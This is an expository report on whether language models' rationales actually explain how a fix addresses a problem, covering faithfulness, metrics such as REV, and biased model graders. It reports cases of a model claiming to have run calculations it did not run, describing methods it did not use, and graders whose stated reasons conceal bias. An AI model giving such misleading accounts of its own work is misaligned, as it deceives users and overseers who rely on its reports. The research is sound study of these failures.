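# Can language models explain how a solution addresses a problem? What fluent rationales show about reasoning

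## What it means to explain how a solution works

People use language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to a request, to find solutions to problems ranging from household repairs to software faults. They often ask the model to explain the solution as well. A *rationale* is the text a model gives as the reason for an answer or a fix, whether it comes before or after the answer. Researchers want to know whether a rationale is true, whether it shows that the model worked the problem out, and whether it matches what went on inside the model. A rationale can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

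Suppose a bicycle tyre goes flat every night, even though its owner pumps it up each morning. Someone suggests pulling the thorn out of the tyre before fitting a new inner tube, and the owner asks how that solves the problem. One possible answer is that you take out the old tube, remove the thorn, fit the new tube and pump it up, and then the tyre stays hard. Another is that the thorn still sticks through the tyre and would pierce the new tube as it did the old one, so removing it prevents another puncture but wouldn't help if the air were escaping at the valve.

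Neither answer contains a mistake, but the one that goes through the steps is a *restatement*, which repeats the problem, the steps or the outcome and leaves out what connects them. The answer about the new tube gives the *causal link*, a statement of how the change made by a fix acts on the cause of the problem.

In *What Every Cyclist Should Know About Flat Tires*, Brown and Allen give the standard advice to patch or replace a punctured tube, to find what punctured it even when replacing it, and to remove the sharp object before putting the tyre back on. They add that valves sometimes leak. Suppose the valve was the trouble all along and the thorn had never gone right through. An owner who removed the thorn and replaced the tube would still find the tyre hard the next morning, because the new tube came with a new valve. The repair would have worked, but the explanation "it worked because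 we pulled out the thorn" would be false.

### Task success, recall and reasoning

A tyre that is still hard in the morning shows *task success*, meaning that the answer or fix is right, however the model reached it. It does not show which step made the fix work, and it shows even less about how the model came to propose the fix.

One possibility is *recall*, in which the model produces an answer, or a close variant of one, that appeared in its training data or that it looked up. Repair guides have printed the advice about thorns so often that a model could repeat it without using any detail of this tyre. It could repeat the better explanation, which includes the valve, in the same way, so even a rationale with a sound causal link may be remembered. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) raises this worry more generally, noting that "smoke" and "fire" appear together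 in training text as effect and cause, so a model can write one after the other from that pattern alone.

The other possibility is *reasoning*, which as a working definition means reaching a conclusion through steps that depend on the facts of the problem, so that changing a relevant fact changes the conclusion accordingly. Suppose the owner adds that the old tube has no hole and that air is bubbling out at the valve. A model that reasons in this sense should still recommend the new tube but stop giving the thorn as the reason. A model that is only repeating stock advice may well keep blaming a thorn. Researchers disagree about what the word should mean, and Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that the usual definitions do not fit the way language models work. The working definition at least describes something testable.

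*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small test of this sort. Anthropic's researchers looked inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it answered a question about the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found internal activity that represented Dallas being in Texas, which fed into separate activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas activity with California activity, the answer changed to Sacramento, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised "Austin" as the reply.

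This fits the working definition closely because the conclusion depended on the intermediate fact. But it is one short question, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The model also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so recall and reasoning can both contribute to the same word.

### How a model writes its reasons

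*Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) describes a large language model as a system that takes some text and assigns probabilities to what word might come next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" or "floor" a high probability and "democracy" a low one. The program picks a word, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. (Strictly, the units are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) The model generates explanations in the same way as answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) therefore stress in *From Plausible to Actionable* that when a model explains its answer, it has no access to the process that produced the answer.

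A *chain of thought* is the text that a model writes before its final answer. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare using one to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add a single word. You would write down intermediate results, because you would have only the board to work from in the next interval. Similarly, a language model can do only a limited amount of computation in each run, and only the text so far carries results from one run to the next. Writing more before answering therefore lets the model do more work on the problem.

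Users can get a chain of thought with an instruction such as "let's think step by step". A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the user doesn't ask for one. The label describes the training and the format of the output, so a reasoning model may or may not reason in the sense of the working definition. Some of the training methods reward only the final answer. Levy and colleagues point out that these methods put no particular constraint on the text before the answer, as long as it helps the model get the answer right.

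That text can be indispensable and still explain very little. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from the earlier ones by a fixed rule:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

For the sixth number this gives 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program that writes one number per run needs to read 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but a person reading that list sees only results and has to guess the rule. The program could also add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one. Its notes would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone who read them literally. Real models may or may not do anything like this, but the example shows that text a model needed to reach an answer doesn't necessarily explain how the model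 reached it.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were conflating two properties of an explanation. A rationale is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. It is *faithful* if it matches what led the model to its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some authors also use "faithful" for text that sticks to what the user supplied, which causes confusion. This report does not use that sense. Neither plausibility nor faithfulness covers whether the explanation is *correct*, meaning true of the problem and the fix, which is what the person with the problem most wants to know.

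Each can occur without the other two. Another of Anthropic's examples illustrates plausibility alone. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. It sometimes gave an answer and said it had run the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of that calculation inside the model. Their method misses a good deal, so this isn't proof, but the model most likely guessed and then wrote the sort of working that usually goes with an answer.

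A rationale can be correct about the problem without convincing its reader or accurately describing the model's reasoning. Suppose, in the tyre example, that a model writes that a thorn is hiding in the tread, and that it can tell from where the hole in the tube lies. The owner has already looked the tyre over, seen nothing, and doesn't believe it. Yet there is a thorn, and it did make the hole. Brown and Allen warn that thorns and slivers of glass do hide. But the model would have written "thorn" wherever the hole was, because that is the stock advice, so its claim to have worked this out from the hole's position is false.

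*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes an imaginary case in which a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. This reassures the doctor, but the prediction actually rests on something like the day of the week of the appointment. If the model had cited the day of the week instead, its explanation would have been faithful, but no doctor would have found it convincing or learned anything true about epilepsy from it. The doctor would, however, have known to disregard the prediction.

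The mixed cases are probably more common, and they cause more trouble. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That correctly explains why 36 + 59 = 95, but the model didn't use that method. The researchers suggest this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide, and nothing forced its explanations to match its method.

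Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a model can also get the answer wrong and give a faithful account of how it did so. Imagine a model that mistakes the leaking valve for a puncture and writes that a tyre which goes soft overnight must have a hole in it, so the owner should look for a thorn. If the model did reason this way, the rationale is faithful even though the reasoning is mistaken, and the owner at least has a chance of catching the bad step.

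A model's written steps sometimes match its internal computation, at least in part. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps used the square root of 64, and the researchers found that intermediate step inside the model too. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Levy and colleagues, who conclude without qualification that such text is not a faithful explanation of the computation behind the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's view seems easier to defend. They expect any readable explanation to lose some detail of the process it describes, so they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by task or input.

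How much a lack of faithfulness matters depends on what the reader intends to rely on. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is a good explanation for a student who asks for the value of 5!, even if the model had memorised 120. A correct explanation is also enough for someone who only wants this tyre mended. But someone who plans to trust the model about the next tyre too has a reason to care how it identified the thorn as the cause.

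### Approving a fix without a full test

The owner of the tyre can wait until morning to see whether the fix worked. A programmer who has to accept or reject a software change can run the existing tests, but they won't cover every situation the software will meet. The doctor may not learn for years whether the prediction was any good. Where tests are missing, the person who approves the fix has to rely on the rationale, and feeling convinced by it is a poor guide. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not have needed the explanation. They are judging how plausible it is instead.

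Training also tends to make explanations plausible. Models learn from text that people wrote, and many are then trained further to produce responses that human raters prefer. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this optimises for text that seems coherent to people, and that it may work against faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Some tests of faithfulness avoid human judgement, but they are indirect and rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results can vary across tasks and models.

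Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating rationales as arguments for a human decision-maker to examine rather than as reports on the model, though they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That requirement seems too strong for a tyre repair, because the owner can check what a rationale says about the tyre on the tyre itself, however the model came to write it. The restatement gives the owner nothing to check beyond the steps themselves, while the better answer mentions a thorn and a valve, both of which the owner can check. The owner can use the valve hole to line the old tube up with the tyre and feel for something sharp where the puncture lies, then wipe some spit over the valve and watch for a bubble.

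## Grading an explanation and recognising a restatement

The two answers about the tyre are easy to tell apart because most people know how a puncture works. Grading is harder when the fix is unfamiliar or there are hundreds of rationales, so it helps to decide beforehand what an explanation of a fix has to contain.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation tells us what an outcome depends on, so that we can work out what would have happened if things had been different. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down wouldn't start one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. The drop in air pressure at least partly explains it, because a different pressure would have brought different weather.

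For the tyre, one such question is whether a new tube would have lasted with the thorn still in place. Another is whether removing the thorn would have helped if the air had been escaping somewhere else. To let the owner answer these questions, a rationale must give the cause of the problem, what the fix changes, the causal link between the two, and a case in which the fix would fail. Woodward does not give this list, but it follows fairly directly from his account.

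| Part | "Take out the old tube, remove the thorn, fit the new tube, pump it up" | "The thorn would pierce the new tube as it did the old one" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the problem | Missing: the answer mentions a thorn but not that it made a hole | The thorn sticks through the tyre and pierced the old tube |
| What the fix changes | The thorn comes out and a new tube goes in | The thorn comes out |
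| Causal link | Missing | With the thorn gone, it can't pierce the new tube |
| A case in which the fix would fail | Missing | Air escaping at the valve |

The restatement earns one mark and the other answer earns four, but a strict grader could object to the fourth mark. If air were escaping at the valve, removing the thorn would not fix the leak, but the whole repair would, because it also replaces the valve. The whole repair would fail if a sharp spoke end were poking through from the wheel side, because it would puncture the new tube as well. The grader therefore has to decide which change the rationale explains before scoring it.

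A restatement can also take the form of an explanation. "The tyre kept going flat because it was losing air" contains "because" and seems to fill the first row, but losing air is just what going flat means. Asking when the fix would fail is a good way to expose a restatement, because the answer isn't in the list of steps. People often leave that answer out of good explanations, so it seems fairer to ask for it before deducting a mark.

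### How students explain worked examples

Textbooks often leave out the causal link too, and students have to supply it themselves. Chi, Bassok and colleagues, in *Self-Explanations* (1989), studied how they do this. Eight students learned Newton's laws of motion from a standard physics textbook and talked aloud while studying three worked examples. One example concerned a weight hanging from three strings. The book tells the student to treat the knot where the strings meet as "the body", but doesn't say why. (The reason is that all three forces act on the knot, and since it stays still, they must cancel out.)

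The students then worked on 12 problems that resembled the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter. Chi and colleagues divided the students by score into two groups of four. The stronger group averaged 82% and the weaker group 46%.

The researchers counted paraphrases together with some other remarks, such as plans to reread a line. This category made up 30% of the stronger students' comments and 34% of the weaker students'. Since the stronger students said more overall, they made more of these remarks, about 15 per example compared with 6. The counts therefore don't show that the weaker students paraphrased the examples while the stronger ones explained them.

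The stronger students made about 16 comments on the physics per example and the weaker ones about 4. Almost all of the stronger students' physics comments (98%) justified something in the example, for instance by giving the conditions for a step, its consequences or its purpose. 65% of the weaker students' comments did so, and the rest put the diagram into words. When the book said that the body stays at rest under three forces, one student remarked that the forces "have to cancel out", since otherwise the body wouldn't be at rest. This is very close to what Woodward asks for, because the student is saying what would have happened if the forces had been different.

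Before seeing the examples, the stronger and weaker students had a similar grasp of Newton's laws, at least by the researchers' measure. The researchers had divided the laws into 12 components, and both groups could state 5.5 of them on average. The two groups also said similar amounts while solving problems, so the stronger students were not simply more talkative.

The study had only eight students, and the researchers formed the groups after seeing the scores, so it can't establish that explaining caused the better results. Chi and other colleagues ran a controlled experiment in 1994, reported in *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding*. According to Matuschak's notes, they prompted one group of students to explain a text to themselves after every sentence and had another group read it twice, so that both spent the same time studying. The students who explained did better at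 recalling the material and at applying it to new problems.

These results suggest that a rationale should lose marks for repeating the steps only if it does nothing else, since good explainers repeat them too. A language model that writes justifications may have recalled them, so the results don't show that it has understood the problem.

### Measuring what a rationale adds

Chi and colleagues needed two judges to classify the comments by hand, which would be slow for thousands of rationales. Some automatic measures instead compare how often a second model correctly predicts the answer with and without the rationale. But a rationale can do well on this test just by containing the answer.

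In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that tries to give no credit for restatement. They compare each rationale with a *vacuous* one, which only joins the question and the answer into a sentence. For one question, about where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, the answer is "refrigerator" and the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

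The measure uses two evaluators, which are language models that the researchers trained to predict the answer. One evaluator, $g'$, reads only the vacuous rationale $b$. The other, $g$, reads the vacuous rationale together with the real rationale $r$. Each assigns a probability to the answer $y$. The score for a question $x$ with that answer and rationale is:

$$\mathrm{REV}(x,y,r) = -\log g'[b](y) + \log g[r,b](y)$$

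Suppose $g'$ assigns "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 given the vacuous sentence. If the real rationale adds that mushrooms spoil quickly unless they stay cold, $g$ might assign it 0.9. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588. A rationale that repeats the vacuous sentence should leave the probability at 0.5, for a score of zero. A rationale about mushrooms growing in damp woods might lower the probability to 0.2, for a score of 0.693 − 1.609 = −0.916.

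Chen and colleagues tried this on a set of everyday questions with human-written explanations. Two older measures gave the vacuous sentences high scores, while REV gave them low ones. They also asked crowdworkers to rate rationales for 230 of the questions, first on whether the rationale justified the answer, then on how much information it added. The workers and REV ranked the four sources of rationales in the same order, with human-written ones at the top. On another dataset, however, even the human-written rationales averaged only 0.08. Most of them followed a template such as "A implies B", so they were largely restatements.

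Because the vacuous sentence already contains the answer, a perfect evaluator could give that answer a probability of 1, and no rationale could then score above zero under REV's formula. REV can give positive scores only because its evaluators assign the answer a probability below 1 even when the input contains it. The scores therefore depend on the weaknesses of the particular evaluators, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the evaluator can change the scores.

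*RORA* (2024), which proposes a rival measure, identifies a related fault. In its experiment, restating the question earned a REV score of 0.436. The human-written rationales in Chen and colleagues' four datasets averaged between 0.08 and 1.39, so a restated question might outscore some real explanations, although the experiments may not be directly comparable. Unlike a human grader, who reads the question before the rationale, REV's evaluators start from the vacuous sentence. A rationale that restates the question can therefore help the evaluator, and REV counts that help as new information. *RORA* avoids this by taking the question into account from the start.

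REV also does not measure whether a rationale is true. Chen and colleagues used it to score chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, two large models of the time. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their rationales had similar average scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as rationales for right ones. The researchers therefore recommend using REV alongside accuracy. A high score shows, at best, that a rationale goes beyond a restatement, not that it is correct.

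### Why readers misjudge explanations

People can judge truth as well as novelty, but they can also mistake a restatement for an explanation. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg and colleagues, 2008) describes a study in which people read about psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some versions also included irrelevant facts about the brain. People with no training in neuroscience and students taking a course in it both found explanations more satisfying with these facts, especially when the explanation was circular. Neuroscience experts did not. A similar explanation for the tyre would be that it went flat because of "a progressive loss of pneumatic pressure", which is circular but sounds technical.

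Fluent arguments can also change what people believe about the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and used the correct answer and one wrong answer from each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each combination of answer and arguments, and the researchers compared their average with ratings from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments.

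One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that many people share their bedrooms. That gives no evidence about the person in the question, only a circumstance that might apply. The table below shows the average changes in human ratings, with two figures in each cell for the researchers' two sets of questions.

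| What people read | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Argument against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both arguments | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

A favourable argument raised the plausibility ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, and an unfavourable one lowered those of correct answers by more than a full point. The researchers tested the shift in ratings for each type of argument in each set of questions, and five of the six shifts were statistically significant. The exception was the effect of favourable arguments in one set (p = 0.069), where the rise for wrong answers and the fall for correct ones partly cancelled out.

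Surprisingly, people rated correct answers lower when they saw arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a writer defends something obvious, readers wonder why it needs defending. This is only a guess, and the people who saw no arguments were in a different study, so the arguments may not account for all of the difference. That objection is weaker for the comparison between arguments for and against an answer, because the researchers collected both sets of ratings in the same way. Ratings of the same wrong answers rose with an argument for them and fell with an argument against them.

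Handing the job to a *model grader*, a language model that scores another model's answers, may not help. Palta and colleagues also gave the questions and arguments to 17 language models, and favourable arguments shifted the models' ratings more than people's. The ratings that OpenAI's models gave to wrong answers rose by 0.88 and 1.03 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, may have favoured its own writing, but the ratings from other companies' models also rose, by 0.82 and 0.92.

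Model graders can also explain their scores, which should make them easier to check. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether these explanations can be trusted. Five small models compared pairs of summaries and gave reasons for their verdicts. In most of the experiments, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. The graders could declare a tie, but without labels or special instructions they almost never did.

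The researchers then attached false labels stating whether a language model or an older kind of program had written each summary. When they later revealed the true labels, the graders changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, even though the summaries were the same. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The graders became 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose the padded summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding. A grader might praise the extra length as "detail". Making one summary sound more confident had similar effects. Someone who read only these explanations would be unlikely to notice the bias.

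The graders were small models judging summaries, so larger models judging explanations of repairs might do better. The researchers also give no confidence intervals. Still, the study gives a good reason to check a grader's verdict by some means other than reading its explanation.

Some graders also read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested part of people's ability to do this. They collected chains of thought that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 easy school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the deleted one. They set the models to always choose the most probable word so that random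 variation could not cause the change.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed four earlier sentences, and the participants had to pick the one whose removal had changed a later sentence. They could also see how the changed sentence began. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

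One of the problems concerns a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters", a figure already given in an earlier sentence. Deleting that earlier sentence made no difference, even though the later one seems to depend on it. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did make a difference. The model could presumably still find the figure in the question, while the remark about steps prompted it to go through the facts one by one.

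This example also shows why the result may be less damning than it looks. After the deletion, the model began its next sentence by considering what to find first, which may have led to the same arithmetic in a different order. The test therefore measures whether people can tell what prompted a sentence, and someone could fail it while still following the maths. Scores also varied by model, from 38% on text from DeepSeek-R1 to only 21% on text from Qwen3-32B, which is below chance. Levy and colleagues are probably right that readers should not infer a model's process from its text alone, but a grader can still read the text to check whether the argument holds.

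### Safeguards for graders

Before reading a rationale for a fix, a grader can use the idea behind REV and write down the least informative version possible. For the tyre, that would be "Removing the thorn and fitting a new tube stops the tyre going flat." Anything in the rationale that only repeats this sentence or lists the steps gets no credit as a causal link. The grader still has to recognise restatements in different words, such as "loss of pneumatic pressure", but they are easier to spot next to the plain version.

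Separate criteria should help as well, but listing them may not be enough. Tapwal and colleagues told their model graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing a summary. The graders became much better at recognising ties, which they found in 71% to 84% of cases. But padding swayed them more than before, moving their verdicts by 9 to 14 percentage points, and 48% to 70% of their explanations used language that fitted the padding. The criteria may have given the graders more reasons to reward the padding, since longer text can seem more complete.

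A stricter procedure worked better. Graders first wrote notes on each criterion, citing the passages that supported them, and then had to base their scores on those notes alone, without changing them. They recognised 82% to 94% of the ties, and padding moved their verdicts by at most 2 percentage points. They still changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts when the researchers revealed the true labels, far below the earlier rate. Someone grading a repair could do the same by copying out the words that state the cause, the change, the causal link and the failing case, and leaving a blank for any that are missing, before giving a score.

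It also helps to hide the later steps of a solution from the grader. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, where model graders assessed maths solutions one step at a time. The graders judged separately whether each step was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it followed from the steps before it. The researchers compared these judgements with labels from human annotators, including mathematics education experts who labelled relevance and coherence.

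Hiding the later steps mainly improved the judgements of correctness. On one set of problems, a small model agreed with 63% of the human labels under a method that showed it the whole solution, and with 90% when the later steps were hidden. GPT-4o's agreement rose only from 90% to 93%. The judgements of relevance and coherence changed little, and some became slightly worse.

Do and colleagues also found that a right final answer doesn't guarantee valid steps. Among solutions with at least one invalid step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and followed from the ones before still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others. A grader who knows that the answer is right, and finds that the text flows well, could easily miss the invalid step. For the same reason, someone grading the explanation of a repair should do so before learning whether the tyre stayed hard.

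None of these procedures can show whether the stated cause is the real one. The most direct way to find out how well a model identifies the real cause is to test it on problems whose cause the grader already knows. For example, a bicycle mechanic could push a short thorn into the tread, where it can't reach the tube, and then loosen the valve. The mechanic would describe the tyre to the model, including the thorn and the bubbles that appear when the valve is wet. If the description left out the bubbles, the thorn would be a sensible guess and the mechanic would learn little from a wrong answer.

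Grading an explanation against a known cause is different from matching it to a model answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against using a single reference explanation as the standard, because people can explain the same decision in several valid ways. They are mainly concerned with ambiguous or subjective tasks, such as identifying hate speech, and there is less room for disagreement about a leak. Even so, "the valve core is loose" and "air is getting past the pin in the valve" may describe the same fault, and a grader who compares wording might reject one of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a layperson may accept technical language that an expert would find flawed, so the grader should know something about valves.

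Suppose the model replies to the mechanic with the better answer from the table, the one about the thorn piercing the new tube. It still contains all four parts, but the cause and the causal link are now false. The other two parts are true: the thorn does come out, and taking it out doesn't help when the air is escaping at the valve. If the mechanic gave one mark for each true part, this false explanation would score two, while the restatement would still score one for listing the steps correctly. It would be better to record the parts separately and fail any explanation that gives the wrong cause, however many of its other parts are true.

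## Asking how one step of a procedure serves another

No published study seems to have graded models' answers to "how does this solve the problem?" this way and counted the restatements, for plans or for other procedures. The claim that models just repeat the steps therefore rests on indirect measures and informal reports.

### Indirect evidence of restating

In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) had Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, explain short programs. Its explanation of a program that kept count of a fisherman's catch had nine steps, including "If the fish's value reaches 0, we delete the fish from the dictionary." This step restates a line of code in English but gives no reason for deleting a fish whose count is zero. Even when asked for a high-level description, Codex usually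 explained the code line by line.

Researchers who study programming courses tend to rank line-by-line explanations below a short statement of what the code is for. But Sarsa and colleagues point out that line-by-line explanations may help a student find a bug, and *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that students preferred them.

*Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) compares how people and eight models explained 877 video clips. Between 15% and 24% of the three-word phrases in a model's explanations also appeared in its explanations of other clips. For two sets of human explanations, the figures were 5% and 8%. The paper says that "Models narrate what is displayed", while people write the missing inference. But the phrase counts don't measure whether an explanation merely restates what is displayed, because a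 writer can use stock phrases to state a sound causal link.

*ARBOR* (2026) describes a tool that labels repeated steps, but only in chains of thought, where repeating a result may just keep it available for later steps. Its results suggest that repeated steps are hard to count. Annotators agreed with 110 of the 176 reasoning failures the tool flagged, and they labeled some steps as repeated that the tool had not.

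Programmers also write short explanations, called commit messages, when they change a program. *Lore* (2026) says that AI coding agents typically just summarise the change in these messages, but it gives no count. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) calls the quality of agents' messages "largely unexplored".

Human programmers often leave out the reason too. The same paper cites research, mostly on people's messages, which found that about 44% omit either what changed or why. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) looks at 277 changes to instruction files for AI agents. It found that 76% of the messages gave the goal of the change, usually by describing what it did, and only 15% said why the change was necessary. If someone did count models' restatements, the figure would mean little without a comparable figure for people doing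 the same task.

All this makes it likely that models often describe when they should explain. It doesn't show how often they do this or whether they do it more than people, and none of it involves someone asking how a repair works.

*CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on recipes, is the closest report on procedures. The researchers noticed "vacuous" explanations from GPT-4o, in which the model said that two steps were independent without saying why. They don't report how many there were. But their study offers another way to approach the problem, which is to ask whether one particular step must come before another, since a model can't answer that by repeating the steps.

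### Whether one step must come before another

A *precondition* is what must hold before a step can work, and an *effect* is what the step changes. Step $i$ must happen before step $j$ if an effect of $i$ is a precondition of $j$. For example, removing the thorn from a tyre must happen before fitting a new tube, because the tube will only last if there is nothing sharp in the tyre. This shared condition is the causal link between the two steps.

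One of the recipes that Lal and colleagues used is for strawberry shortcakes. In step 8 the cook places the dough on a baking tray, in step 9 bakes it, and in step 10 moves the shortcakes to a wire rack to cool. Must step 8 happen before step 10? It must, because step 8 puts the dough on the tray, which baking requires, and baking produces the shortcakes, which cooling requires. This explanation depends on step 9, which the question doesn't mention.

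In step 10 the cook cools the shortcakes, and in step 11 the cook mixes butter with lemon zest. Step 11 doesn't depend on step 10, so the cook could mix the butter while the shortcakes are in the oven. The answer to "Must step 10 happen before step 11?" is therefore no. "First you cool the shortcakes, then you mix the butter" is true of the recipe as written, but it gives no reason for the order.

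Even the paper's example of independent steps seems to have the wrong explanation. Step 7 is to add sugar and beat "until stiff peaks form", and step 12 is to beat cream until it begins to thicken. The paper's answer to whether step 12 must happen after step 7 is no, because the sugar goes into the dough and the cream into the filling. But cream forms stiff peaks and dough doesn't, so the sugar probably goes into the cream once it has begun to thicken. The printed recipe also has the cook roll out the dough after baking it, so some steps may be out of order. The answer is still "no", but because step 7 depends on step 12, which should come first.

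### When models read order as dependence

Lal and colleagues made their test, CaT-Bench, from 57 recipes in a collection that already recorded which steps depended on which. It has 2,840 yes-or-no questions, half about dependent pairs of steps and half about independent ones. (The paper's introduction gives 4,260, which may include another 1,420 questions about recipes in which the researchers had swapped two independent steps.)

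They scored the models by F1, which combines two measures. For the dependent pairs, precision $P$ is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of dependent pairs to which it says "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4o had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.92 on these pairs, for an F1 of 0.67. For the independent pairs, where the right answer is "no", its precision was 0.71 but its recall was only 0.19, for an F1 of 0.30. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.49, about the same as guessing.

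A recall of 0.19 means that GPT-4o answered "yes" for 81% of the independent pairs. This is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that models infer dependence from the order of steps on the page. But in another test, the researchers swapped two independent steps in the recipe and asked the same question about the same step numbers. A model that relied on position alone would answer "yes" both times, but GPT-4o changed its answer in 52% of cases. It must have used something about the steps themselves, perhaps the order in which cooks usually do them. Llama 3 8B, a small model that scored no better than GPT-4o, gave the same answer 84% of the time. The researchers call this robust, but a model that always answered "yes" would also be consistent.

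GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.70 when it had to explain its answer afterwards, mostly because it correctly identified more of the independent pairs (57%). When it had to write its reasons before answering, it scored only 0.60. The higher score is odd because an explanation written after the answer can't have helped the model find it. The prompts in the paper's examples call for an explanation of "why or why not" a step must come first, which could make the model more likely to answer "no". That might explain the improvement over bare answers, but both orders seem to have used this wording, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

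The comparison between reasoning before answering and explaining afterwards covered only GPT-4o, and it doesn't show that reasoning first is a bad idea in general. When asked about the same pair of steps in two ways ("must $i$ happen before $j$?" and "must $j$ happen after $i$?"), GPT-4o gave matching answers 84% of the time if it reasoned first and 67% if it explained afterwards. The best score overall, 0.80, came from o1-preview, an early reasoning model. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

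### Good ratings for wrong answers

Lal and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate the explanations for 480 of the questions. Three people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for whether it contained the relevant details. GPT-4o's explanations averaged 3.84. When the researchers changed the rating to zero wherever the model's yes-or-no answer was wrong, the average fell to 2.93.

The difference of 0.91 comes entirely from ratings of explanations of wrong answers. GPT-4o answered about 71% of the full set of questions correctly. If its accuracy was the same on these 480, explanations of wrong answers averaged about 3.1 and explanations of right answers about 4.1. The raters therefore noticed some difference, but they still rated explanations of wrong answers around the middle of the scale on average.

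The researchers make too much of the average of 2.93 when they compare it with 3, the neutral rating. The average counts each wrong answer as 0, although the lowest rating anyone could give was 1. Even with a 5 for every right answer, GPT-4o would have averaged only 3.55, because it was wrong 29% of the time.

Raters gave a 5 to one of GPT-4's explanations about a cheesecake recipe. GPT-4 said that the cook must put a dish of boiling water in the oven after crushing the biscuits, because the water goes in just before baking and the biscuit base comes earlier. The paper presents this as a good answer, but it looks doubtful by the test of preconditions and effects, because the cook can put the water in the oven without having crushed the biscuits. The raters may have liked the answer because it describes the usual order well.

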